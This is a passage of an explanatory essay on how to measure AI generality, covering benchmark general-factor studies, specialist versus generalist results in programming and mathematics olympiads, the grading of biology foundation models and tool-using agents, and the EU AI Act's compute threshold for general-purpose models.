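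Dhar and colleagues adopt this approach for language models and argue that the result then no longer depends on which tasks a tester happens to sample. But they write the spread differently, as S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the problems a model solves, and this creates two problems that the original formula doesn't have. First, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 8 has a spread of 6.5, against 2.3 for one that stops at 4, so the stronger model counts as less general. Second, a model that solves only problems of difficulty 6 to 10 also has a spread of 2.3, so it counts as just as general as one that solves everything from 0 to 4.

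### Whether the grid needs independent scales

The best defence of the grid is that it only needs a system's place on one scale to leave its place on the other open, even if the scales aren't independent by definition. The grid meets that condition because AlphaFold performs extremely well in a narrow domain, while the chatbots of 2023 handled a broad range of tasks without being experts.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. A system that reaches the 100th percentile on one task in ten could have any value of G(50) from 10% to 100%. The only restriction, a weak one, is that breadth cannot increase as the threshold rises. Many useful measurements depend on a second quantity in this way. An electric car's range depends on its speed, but buyers can compare the ranges of cars tested at the same speed.

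Each row of the General column does fix a threshold, so a rating of Competent AGI is a claim about G(50) and a rating of Expert AGI is a claim about G(90). The rows of the Narrow column show how well a system does its own task or tasks, but not how many tasks that covers. A system like C can therefore belong in two cells. Its four best tasks would put it at Level 4 in the Narrow column, and its full set of scores would make it an Emerging AGI if the 10th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person. The leading language models of 2023 have two entries on the grid for the same reason, and the two entries are points on one curve.

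Publishing the whole curve would be more informative than either entry and would let readers choose the threshold that matters to them. Someone who wants a cheap assistant for routine office work might look at G(50), while a hospital might look at G(99). But testers would first have to settle the list of tasks and their weights, which Morris and colleagues admit they have not done.

The two occupied cells show only that neither scale determines the other. Depth and breadth could still be strongly linked across AI systems as a whole, just as taller people usually weigh more even though some short people are heavy and some tall people are light.

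## Whether depth and breadth go together in tested systems

Researchers have two ways to test whether depth and breadth go together in practice. Some compare many AI systems' scores across many benchmarks to see whether the systems that do well on one also do well on the rest. This can show whether general systems improve evenly. Others compare a specialised system with a general one on the specialist's task. Only this second method can show whether breadth lets a system catch up with a specialist.

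### Correlated scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Correlation measures this tendency. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. People's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold when every pair of tests correlates positively.

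Principal component analysis condenses all these correlations into one figure. Picture a graph with one axis for each benchmark, on which every AI system is a point. The analyst first rescales the scores so that every benchmark has the same spread. If the systems that are good at one benchmark are good at them all, the points form a long, thin cloud, and one line through the cloud describes most of the differences between systems. That line is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the fraction of all those differences that it captures. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

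share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With 12 uncorrelated benchmarks, the share is 1/12, or about 8%. It rises to 54% if every correlation is 0.5, and to 100% if every correlation is 1. Factor analysis, a related method, is designed to exclude whatever is peculiar to a single test. Researchers use the term "general factor" for what all the tests have in common.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in language models. They used scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models there were slight variations of others, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered everyday common sense, school mathematics, reading passages about history, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average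 correlation of 0.73. With a correlation of that size, scores on one test account for about half of the variance in scores on the other. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across the tests, compared with 40–50% in people.

Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four distinct abilities beneath the general factor, but the scores did not fit that structure. A general factor and one weaker factor, shared by the knowledge and reading tests, fitted better. They suggested that scores might correlate more strongly in language models than in people partly because models do not get tired and can take much longer tests, which produce steadier scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also rather similar, and none measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call their finding artificial general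 intelligence.

Later studies found a similar pattern in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute follows the general factor over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers only the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks.

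In the newest of these studies, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 entries from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Each entry had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. Some entries are the same model with different reasoning settings.

| Study | Entries analysed | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
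| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, since the studies used different methods and different numbers of benchmarks. Krakauer's 90% also has a higher baseline, because one dimension would account for 20% even if the five benchmarks were unrelated. But in all four studies, one dimension describes most of the differences between language models. Depth and breadth therefore go together among generalists. A model that improves on one benchmark usually improves on the others, so it passes more tasks at any fixed threshold.

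### What lies behind the general factor

A general factor does not have to be a single ability. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and language models' scores on different tests could similarly correlate because something else raises them all.

Model size may explain part of the correlation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's position on the general factor and its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in a large set of leaderboard results appeared to be a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after the scores were adjusted for size, which is about as strong as the correlation psychologists find in people.

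Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used the release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between systems on the general factor. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the sample was small, and the true change could be anywhere from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for his 19 models, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between his benchmarks stayed positive.

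Whether to remove the effect of release date depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether next year's model will be better across the board should keep it, while someone choosing between two models released in the same month should remove it. Zhu points out that removing it also removes real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods.

The studies also differ on how much a single score leaves out. Zhu predicted systems' scores on each of the four work-like benchmarks from their scores on the other 11. The plain average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the differences between systems, and three separate factors accounted for 81%. The three factors had this small advantage with the simplest prediction methods, which also fitted best, but the average did better with methods that use decision trees. An overall score is therefore a good first guess at how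 a model will do on an unfamiliar benchmark, though some results will differ from it.

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models to produce as many different, coherent ideas as they could in answer to scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. The scores had a correlation of 0.76 with those from an existing test that asks for ideas on general topics, but the models ranked differently on the two tests. OpenAI's models improved a great deal on the general questions but levelled off on the scientific ones, while Anthropic's did relatively better on science. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and worse in nanoscience.

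Mathur and colleagues also report that stronger models were less consistent, giving very many ideas on some questions and few on others, while weak models gave a few on every question. The test's design partly explains this, because the number of ideas has no upper limit and weak models had little room to vary. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and another language model judged whether the ideas were coherent and new.

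### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer's title refers to a rise and fall. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share for the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
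| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every laboratory took the same approach of using larger models and more data, so all abilities improved together. From 2024 the laboratories began to diverge, and some built reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. These did especially well on hard mathematics and science. If he is right, later gains in depth have come with smaller gains in breadth.

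The figure for the last period is very weak evidence. Even if four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance on average, because four points cannot spread out in four independent directions. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he ran the standard check of comparing the real data with randomly shuffled data, he found only one reliable factor in each group large enough to test.

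The earlier decline has more support. With a fifth benchmark added, made up of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. Neither period lasted much more than a year, so there was less time for general progress to push all the scores up together. But each figure depends on only seven models. The best models were also nearing full marks on some of the older benchmarks. When every model scores above 90%, luck accounts for more of the differences, and the correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities are still linked. Zhu's 79%, from newer and harder benchmarks in July 2026, suggests that the general factor has not collapsed.

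*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also claims that the general factor hides specialisation. Krakauer compared each model's benchmark scores with what its overall level predicts. The differences were negatively correlated for seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models trade off one ability against another.

However, the calculation itself would produce almost the same average. After a model's overall level is removed, its remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its own level on one benchmark must be below it on others. If K benchmarks count equally, this forces an average correlation of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of +0.59, while the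 correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science was −0.80. Models do seem to differ in their relative strengths, but a model can be relatively weak at arithmetic and still be better at it than every earlier model.

### Why these samples miss AlphaFold

These studies cover only language models and benchmarks that a language model can attempt. None includes AlphaFold or Stockfish, so none has data on the grid's cell for superhuman specialists.

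If AlphaFold were added to Zhu's sample, it would score 0 on all 12 benchmarks and look like an extremely weak chatbot. Because it would rank last on every benchmark, it would strengthen the correlations between them and make the general factor look more dominant.

The opposite happens if the benchmarks also include protein structure prediction. Suppose five chatbots score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a language benchmark and 0 on the protein benchmark, and AlphaFold scores 0 and 100. The correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.87. Without AlphaFold, the correlation would be undefined because every protein score would be 0. The strength of the link between depth and breadth therefore depends on which systems and benchmarks the researchers collect, much as breadth depends on which tasks they count. A finding about 591 language models may not hold for other kinds of systems.

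### Specialists and generalists in programming contests

Programming contests allow a direct comparison of general and specialised systems, because both can attempt the same problems and a computer marks the answers. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest in which secondary-school pupils write programs to solve six difficult problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points and is divided into subtasks, so an incomplete solution can earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and receive their best mark on each subtask.

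OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general reasoning model. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with extra training on hard programming problems and a human-designed contest strategy. The third, o3, is a later general model that does not use the strategy.

For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on 256 test inputs that it had also generated. It grouped together programs that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula then ranked the groups, marking down programs that failed tests and groups the system had already tried. The system then submitted the best-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

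In the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 out of 600, at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so its selection strategy added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal cut-off of about 360, because it had often written a good program but failed to select it.

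OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal. The model had learned some of its own ways of checking answers, which did part of what the hand-designed strategy had done. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its outputs with those of a faster, more complicated one.

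Because o3 was a newer model with more training, the result is not a clear win for the generalist. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI says that the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that the company searched for leaked problems. A fair test of specialisation would compare each model with its own specialised version. The paper includes this comparison for o1, using simulated contests from the website Codeforces, which rates programmers on a scale similar to Elo.

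| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but o3, the newer general model, scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. The gain from specialisation was therefore large but short-lived. The paper's figures do not show how well o3 would have done with the same extra training and strategy.

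NVIDIA researchers have since tried specialisation on newer models. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 contest problems and had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write step-by-step solutions. They then trained two of NVIDIA's general models on these solutions. Nemotron-3-Nano uses 3 billion parameters at a time, and Nemotron-3-Ultra uses 55 billion. They also trained the smaller model by trial and error, rewarding each program that earned full marks.

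The table gives the results for a single attempt at each problem. The second test, LiveCodeBench Pro, is another set of contest problems.

| Model | Type | IOI 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Small, general | 21.7% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Small, specialised | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Large, general | 45.5% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Large, specialised | 50.7% | 74.5% |
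| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 56.8% | 78.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% | 83.8% |

Specialisation more than doubled the small model's olympiad score and put it ahead of the large general model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters at once. The large model gained much less from specialisation, probably because it had already learned more. But two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2, beat both specialised models on both tests. Training on contest problems increased a model's depth, but choosing a better general model made a bigger difference.

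### What a search procedure adds

A single attempt understates what these systems can do in a contest, where they can make 50 submissions. Ficek and colleagues use a procedure called GenCorrect, in which the model writes up to 200 programs and the procedure submits ten that differ as much as possible. GenCorrect then gives the model the automated judge's scores for each subtask, along with some of the earlier programs, and the model tries again. Five rounds use all 50 submissions.

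With a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad problems, the specialised small model scored 291 points and the specialised large model 304. With GenCorrect they scored 468 and 502, above the gold cut-off of about 438. Search therefore added more points than the extra training had. Feedback also matters, since both models stopped improving sooner on a university contest where the judges say only whether a whole program is correct.

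General models benefit from search too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They had it write large numbers of programs, grouped the programs by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. Only the procedure around the model was specialised.

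For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues built a version of their large model specially for the contest, after testing changes on the 2025 problems. They ran it before the organisers released the problems publicly, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold cut-off of 361.12. The team believes this is the first time an AI system has beaten the top human score on a set of IOI problems. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

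This result alone does not count as superhuman programming on DeepMind's grid, because the contestants are school pupils and some adults are better at contest programming than the best of them. It also shows that the word "specialist" has become less clear. AlphaFold can only predict protein structures, while the contest system started as a general model and probably still has many of its other abilities. Like the leading language models of 2023, it could have two entries on the grid, a high one in the Narrow column for contest programming and a lower one in the General column.

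### Mathematics

General models have overtaken specialists in olympiad mathematics as well. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. AlphaProof searches for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed up to three days for some. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini earned 35 points. It worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and finished within the time limit for human contestants.

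This comparison has the same weakness as the one between o1-ioi and o3, because the generalist was a year newer. DeepMind had also given it worked solutions to mathematics problems and some advice on olympiad questions, so it was not purely general. The specialists had an advantage that the medals do not reflect, because a computer can confirm that a formal proof is correct, whereas people had to mark Gemini's written answers.

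### What separates the two groups

Broad training seems to have produced depth in programming and mathematics, but in protein structure prediction the specialist AlphaFold still set the standard at the 2024 round of CASP. Specialists also appear to be ahead in chess, since Musser's method for getting a chatbot to play at a superhuman level was to have it call Stockfish, though this is only indirect evidence of how well chatbots play by themselves.

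Fast checking is one possible explanation, but it cannot explain by itself which kind of system leads, because it helps any system that can practise or search, whether general or specialised. A computer can run a contest program in seconds, so a system can write thousands and keep the ones that work, while determining a protein structure by experiment can take months. But chess results are also quick to check, because a computer can play a game to the end and see who won.

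A better explanation is how much the task overlaps with everything else the generalist has learned. Solving a written contest problem takes reading, mathematics and programming, which a language model also learns from huge amounts of other material. The correlations among benchmarks support this, since models that are good at mathematics and science also tend to be good at programming. Protein structure prediction, however, relies mainly on comparing related sequences and arranging atoms in space, and training on more essays is unlikely to help much with either.

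Chess engines get much of their strength from examining enormous numbers of positions. A language model can examine far fewer, because it has to run billions of parameters to produce each word. AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish despite a much slower search, because its network, trained only on chess, evaluated positions better. To play as well, a general system would need to match either the engines' search speed or the quality of AlphaZero's evaluations.

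This explanation is based on a few tasks, and in both the programming and mathematics contests the generalist was newer than the specialist. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether generalists overtake specialists first on tasks whose scores correlate strongly with the general factor, and later or not at all on tasks that use unusual data or very fast search.

Even where generalists perform best, specialists may be cheaper to run. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC did better on the 2025 olympiad problems than gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model of about the same active size as Nemotron. The two general models each scored about 41% on a single attempt. This comparison supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system with limited energy does better by concentrating it. GLM 5.2, a generalist, still scored far higher on the same problems, so a user who cares only about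 the best answer would choose it, while one who has to run the model millions of times might prefer the small specialist.

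## Where models that span a whole domain fall

Developers made the programming system that beat the 2026 olympiad contestants by specialising a general model. Some biology models have instead become broader. AlphaFold 2 only predicts the shapes of proteins, but newer models also handle DNA and drug molecules, or design proteins that do not exist in nature. These newer models do many tasks, all within molecular biology.

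DeepMind's grid has no obvious place for a model that spans a whole domain. Morris and colleagues describe the Narrow column as a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and the General column as a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. A model that covers much of molecular biology does what a biologist would consider a wide range of non-physical tasks, but it can't write a letter or teach itself a new skill. Its tasks aren't clearly scoped either if biologists keep finding new uses for it.

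Part of the trouble is that a system can fit both descriptions. A program that could fill in every tax form in the world would have a clearly scoped set of tasks and also a very wide range of them. "Clearly scoped" refers to how sharply a system's tasks are bounded, and "wide range" refers to how much falls within those bounds.

### Five cases

AlphaFold 2 is the simplest case because it does one task. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024, takes a list of molecules and predicts the shape of the complex they form. The list can include proteins, DNA, RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) and small molecules such as drugs.

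ESM3 and Evo 2 are foundation models that can both predict and design. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino-acid sequence, shape and function, and can fill in parts that a user leaves blank. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. If it gives a mutated gene a much lower probability than the normal version, the mutation is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to weed out harmful changes. Evo 2 can also use this skill to write new DNA one letter at a time.

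The fourth case is a language model that developers have trained further on material from one field, such as law or medicine. NVIDIA's Nemotron models for programming contests are an example. The fifth is a general agent, a language model that can run other programs and sends questions about protein shapes to AlphaFold.

Of the five, Morris and colleagues rated only AlphaFold 2, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who devised the generality scale from G.0 to G.5, rated none. The other ratings in the table are therefore inferences from the published definitions.

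| Case | DeepMind grid | Generality scale | Ability profile | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Superhuman Narrow AI | G.1 | Close to zero | No credit for the finished network |
| AlphaFold 3 | Narrow, with a row that depends on the type of complex | G.2, or G.1 if all structure prediction is one task | Close to zero | No credit for the finished network |
| ESM3 or Evo 2 | Probably Narrow, with no clear rule for the row | Between G.2 and G.3, but closer to G.2 | Close to zero | No answer without new tests |
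| Language model adapted to one field | General, with a higher Narrow entry for its field | G.3 | A full profile that barely registers the extra training | Depends mostly on the original model |
| Agent that calls AlphaFold | General, with a Superhuman Narrow entry if the tool counts | G.3 | A full profile with a small gain | AlphaFold adds nothing |

AlphaFold 3 counts as Narrow because its output is always the shape of a set of molecules. Its performance level is harder to settle. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold superhuman at a single task, predicting one protein's structure from its sequence. AlphaFold 3 does that task and several others, and it may not be equally good at all of them. At the 2024 round of CASP, the blind test of structure prediction, expert groups still beat AlphaFold's default predictions of protein complexes.

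Morris and colleagues do not clearly say how their grid combines a specialist's results on different tasks, so a developer and a critic could truthfully give the same model different labels. The grid's rule that a system must reach a level on most tasks could apply to such a specialist, but they explain it only for general systems. Suppose a biology model reaches Level 5 on three tasks, Level 2 on three others and Level 1 on two more. A grader who goes by its best task would call it Superhuman Narrow AI. A grader who requires a level on more than half the tasks would call it Competent, since it reaches at least Level 2 on six of the eight. One who requires it on 90% of them would call it Emerging.

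The generality scale suits AlphaFold 3 better. Level G.2 is for closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective, and predicting the shapes of different complexes fits that well. ESM3 and Evo 2 fit less well because they have two different objectives, predicting what biologists measure and designing new molecules that work. But they don't meet G.3, which requires several domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. Design might count as creativity, but the models work in only one domain.

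G.2 is the better rating of the two because neither model can help with anything outside molecular biology. The scale also orders the cases sensibly, with AlphaFold 2 at the bottom, the newer biology models above it, and chatbots at the top. A two-column grid cannot show that order because it puts all the biology models in the same column.

### Where ability profiles and learning speed stop helping

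An ability profile cannot separate the three biology cases, because none of the models can take the tests. It can grade the adapted language model, but it would probably not show what the extra training achieved. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes specialist knowledge under memory, with law, medicine, finance and programming among the subjects. Further training on law could improve a model's score there. But the human baseline is a sample of educated adults, few of whom are lawyers. If the original model already knew more law than 99% of the sample, further training could raise its percentile by one point at most, even if it ended up knowing as much as the best law professors.

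Chollet's measure of learning efficiency gives no credit to finished programs, so it can't show that AlphaFold 3 is broader than AlphaFold 2. Of the four schemes, his degrees of generalisation come closest to describing a model that spans a domain. "Broad" generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that a system's makers did not foresee.

Experiments could test whether ESM3 or Evo 2 has broad generalisation. Testers could choose a molecular biology task that the developers had not prepared for and count how many examples the model needed to reach a set level of accuracy. For comparison, they could train an ordinary program from scratch on the same task. If the foundation model needed 50 examples and the ordinary program 5,000, its earlier training would have made it a much faster learner within biology. The result would not show how fast it could learn chess.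 Chollet would also count the model's starting knowledge against it, which matters for a model already trained on trillions of letters of DNA.

Connecting AlphaFold to an agent gives the agent a skill without any learning, so its learning speed stays the same. If an agent worked out how to use an unfamiliar biology program from its manual, it would have learned something, and a test of learning speed could measure that.

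### One model in two cells

Morris and colleagues classify the leading language models of 2023, such as ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI overall but as Competent Narrow AI "for a subset of tasks", such as short essays and simple programming. They say individual systems may "straddle" different points on the grid.

The word "narrow" therefore has two meanings on the grid. It describes the whole of AlphaFold, which can do nothing outside its task, but only the abilities of ChatGPT that a grader chose to assess. ChatGPT shares the Competent Narrow cell with Siri and with programs that detect abusive comments, though it can do far more than they can. A reader can't tell from the Narrow column alone which meaning applies to a system.

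Whether a chatbot is graded as narrow or general matters when people use the grid to decide how to work with it. In Morris and colleagues' table of roles, a Competent Narrow AI is likely to succeed as a tool and might succeed as a consultant. An Emerging AGI is likely to succeed as a consultant and might succeed as a collaborator. A chatbot with both entries therefore gets a more modest role from its narrow entry, even though that entry has the higher performance level. For essay writing, the narrow entry is the better guide to quality, but only the general entry suggests that the chatbot could also discuss the reader's objections, find sources or translate the essay.

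The two entries can also mislead people about risk. In 2023 the choice of entry made no difference, because Morris and colleagues expect much the same risks from narrow systems as from general ones below Expert level. It would matter for a general model at Level 4 or 5, where they think extreme risks are most likely to emerge. Such a model might also have a Superhuman Narrow entry for mathematics, but that would not make it as predictable as a chess program.

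A language model adapted to one field would have two entries for the same reason. Suppose a general model reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks, ten of which are legal. After further training on legal material, it reaches the 90th percentile on all ten but gets worse at some other tasks. If it still reaches the 50th percentile on 55 tasks, it keeps its Competent AGI rating under a simple majority rule and gains an Expert Narrow entry for law. If it does so on only 45, its general rating falls to Emerging AGI, even though it has become more useful to its intended users.

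Developers often restrict a model without changing its abilities, for example by instructing a legal assistant to refuse questions outside law. Such restrictions don't affect a system's place on the grid, which is based on what the system could do. The restricted assistant would therefore stay in the General column, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who grade agents as deployed, could reasonably put it at G.2.

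ESM3 cannot be listed in both columns this way, because it does not do enough tasks for a General entry at any level. A grader could give it several Narrow entries, perhaps one for predicting protein shapes and another for designing proteins. Listing a model in both columns works for a general model with specialist strengths, but it does not settle how to grade a specialist that covers a whole field.

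### The model or the whole system

The grade in the fifth case depends on whether the grader rates the agent's language model alone or the agent together with AlphaFold. The language model alone cannot predict protein structures nearly as well as AlphaFold, but the agent and AlphaFold together can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* argues for rating the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules.

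Burnell and colleagues give a practical reason for testing whole systems. Outsiders may be unable to test the core model by itself, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They also point out that testing the model alone would reveal little about how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain, too, has systems with different functions, and nobody would insist on testing a person's language areas without the rest of the brain.

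Burnell and colleagues concede that the approach has drawbacks. It makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the harness, the software that developers build around it. They compare this to concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. Two companies could use the same language model and get different ratings because only one had connected it to AlphaFold.

The effect on a general rating is usually small, however. Suppose a model reaches the 50th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 99th on none. For five of the tasks it fails, such as chess, someone has published a program that beats every person. Once the model can run those programs, the system reaches the 50th percentile on 65 tasks and the 99th on 5. It is still a Competent AGI if the rule requires a simple majority of tasks, and still an Emerging AGI if the rule requires 90%. But the programs now qualify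 it for five Superhuman Narrow entries.

"Built-in" also needs a definition. AlphaFold is clearly built into a system if the developers ship them together. But an agent that can search the internet and install software might find a structure predictor without being designed to. If that counts as built-in, the agent's range includes every public program it can operate.

Burnell and colleagues want the people in the human baseline to have the same tools as the system, which would change the agent's rating considerably. Without AlphaFold, hardly anyone in a sample of educated adults could predict a protein's shape, so the agent would beat nearly all of them. With AlphaFold, an adult who pasted in the right sequence would get about the same prediction as the agent. The test would then measure skill at using AlphaFold instead of the ability to predict a protein's shape.

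An agent's use of tools is still worth measuring, because a superhuman tool helps only when the agent uses it properly. *Defining AI Agents* describes a benchmark that marks a response as correct if the agent calls all the right tools with the right inputs, or calls none when it needs none. The survey also describes an index that gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use one. Suppose an agent gets ten questions about protein shapes. It uses AlphaFold correctly on seven, makes up its own answer to two, and enters the wrong sequence once. Its index is (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. Users would get reliable predictions for only seven questions, so the agent would be much worse at predicting structures than AlphaFold.

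*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists tool use as a separate ability under generation. An agent connected to AlphaFold could therefore get credit in its profile both for operating the tool and for the problems it solves with it.

### The European Union's test for general-purpose models

Officials also have to decide which models are general. The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition resembles the grid's General column, but it does not mention learning new skills and sets no percentile for competence.

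The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the definition gives companies no specific criteria to check, and say that a precise list of the tasks a model must perform is not feasible. Morris and colleagues left the task set to future testers for much the same reason, but the Commission needed a rule that companies could apply straight away. It used training compute and the type of output as stand-ins for generality. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations such as one multiplication) to train it, and if it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

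The Commission chose training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate. A common rule of thumb for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small units of text on which the model trains. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The law's preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if they trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the data. The threshold turns this remark into a figure.

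The type of output matters because the Commission believes that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The Commission acknowledges that models that make images or video usually have a narrower range, but its guidelines include them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, reports that the original threshold was 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains that its examples of general-purpose models below 10²³ FLOP were trained by academic groups and non-profits only for research, and it decided that such models were not typical of those the law should cover.

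The stand-ins are only a first check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. The guidelines describe nine models that fall outside the law's definition.

| What developers trained the model to do | Compute (FLOP) | Result of the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Handle ordinary text, but without competence at a wide range of tasks | 10²² | Not general-purpose |
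| Turn speech into text | 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Turn text into speech | 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Increase the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Fill in damaged parts of images | 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Generate music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Generate sound effects, with poor speech | 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Play chess or video games | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose |
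| Model the weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose |

In six of the nine cases, the first check gives the wrong answer, and the Commission corrects it by noting that the model can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. The examples illustrate exceptions, so they don't show how often the check fails in practice. But they do show that the Commission still has to judge what makes a set of tasks narrow, and the guidelines give examples but no general test.

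Under this approach, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 fall outside the definition. They do not generate language, images or video, and they resemble the model of physical systems in the table. A large genome model is a harder case. Suppose developers train one with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Treating each letter as a token gives 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twenty times the threshold. Its output might count as text, since it is a string of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. But a model cannot use DNA to hold a conversation or explain an argument, so the Commission's reasons for choosing language do not apply, and the model probably fails the first check.

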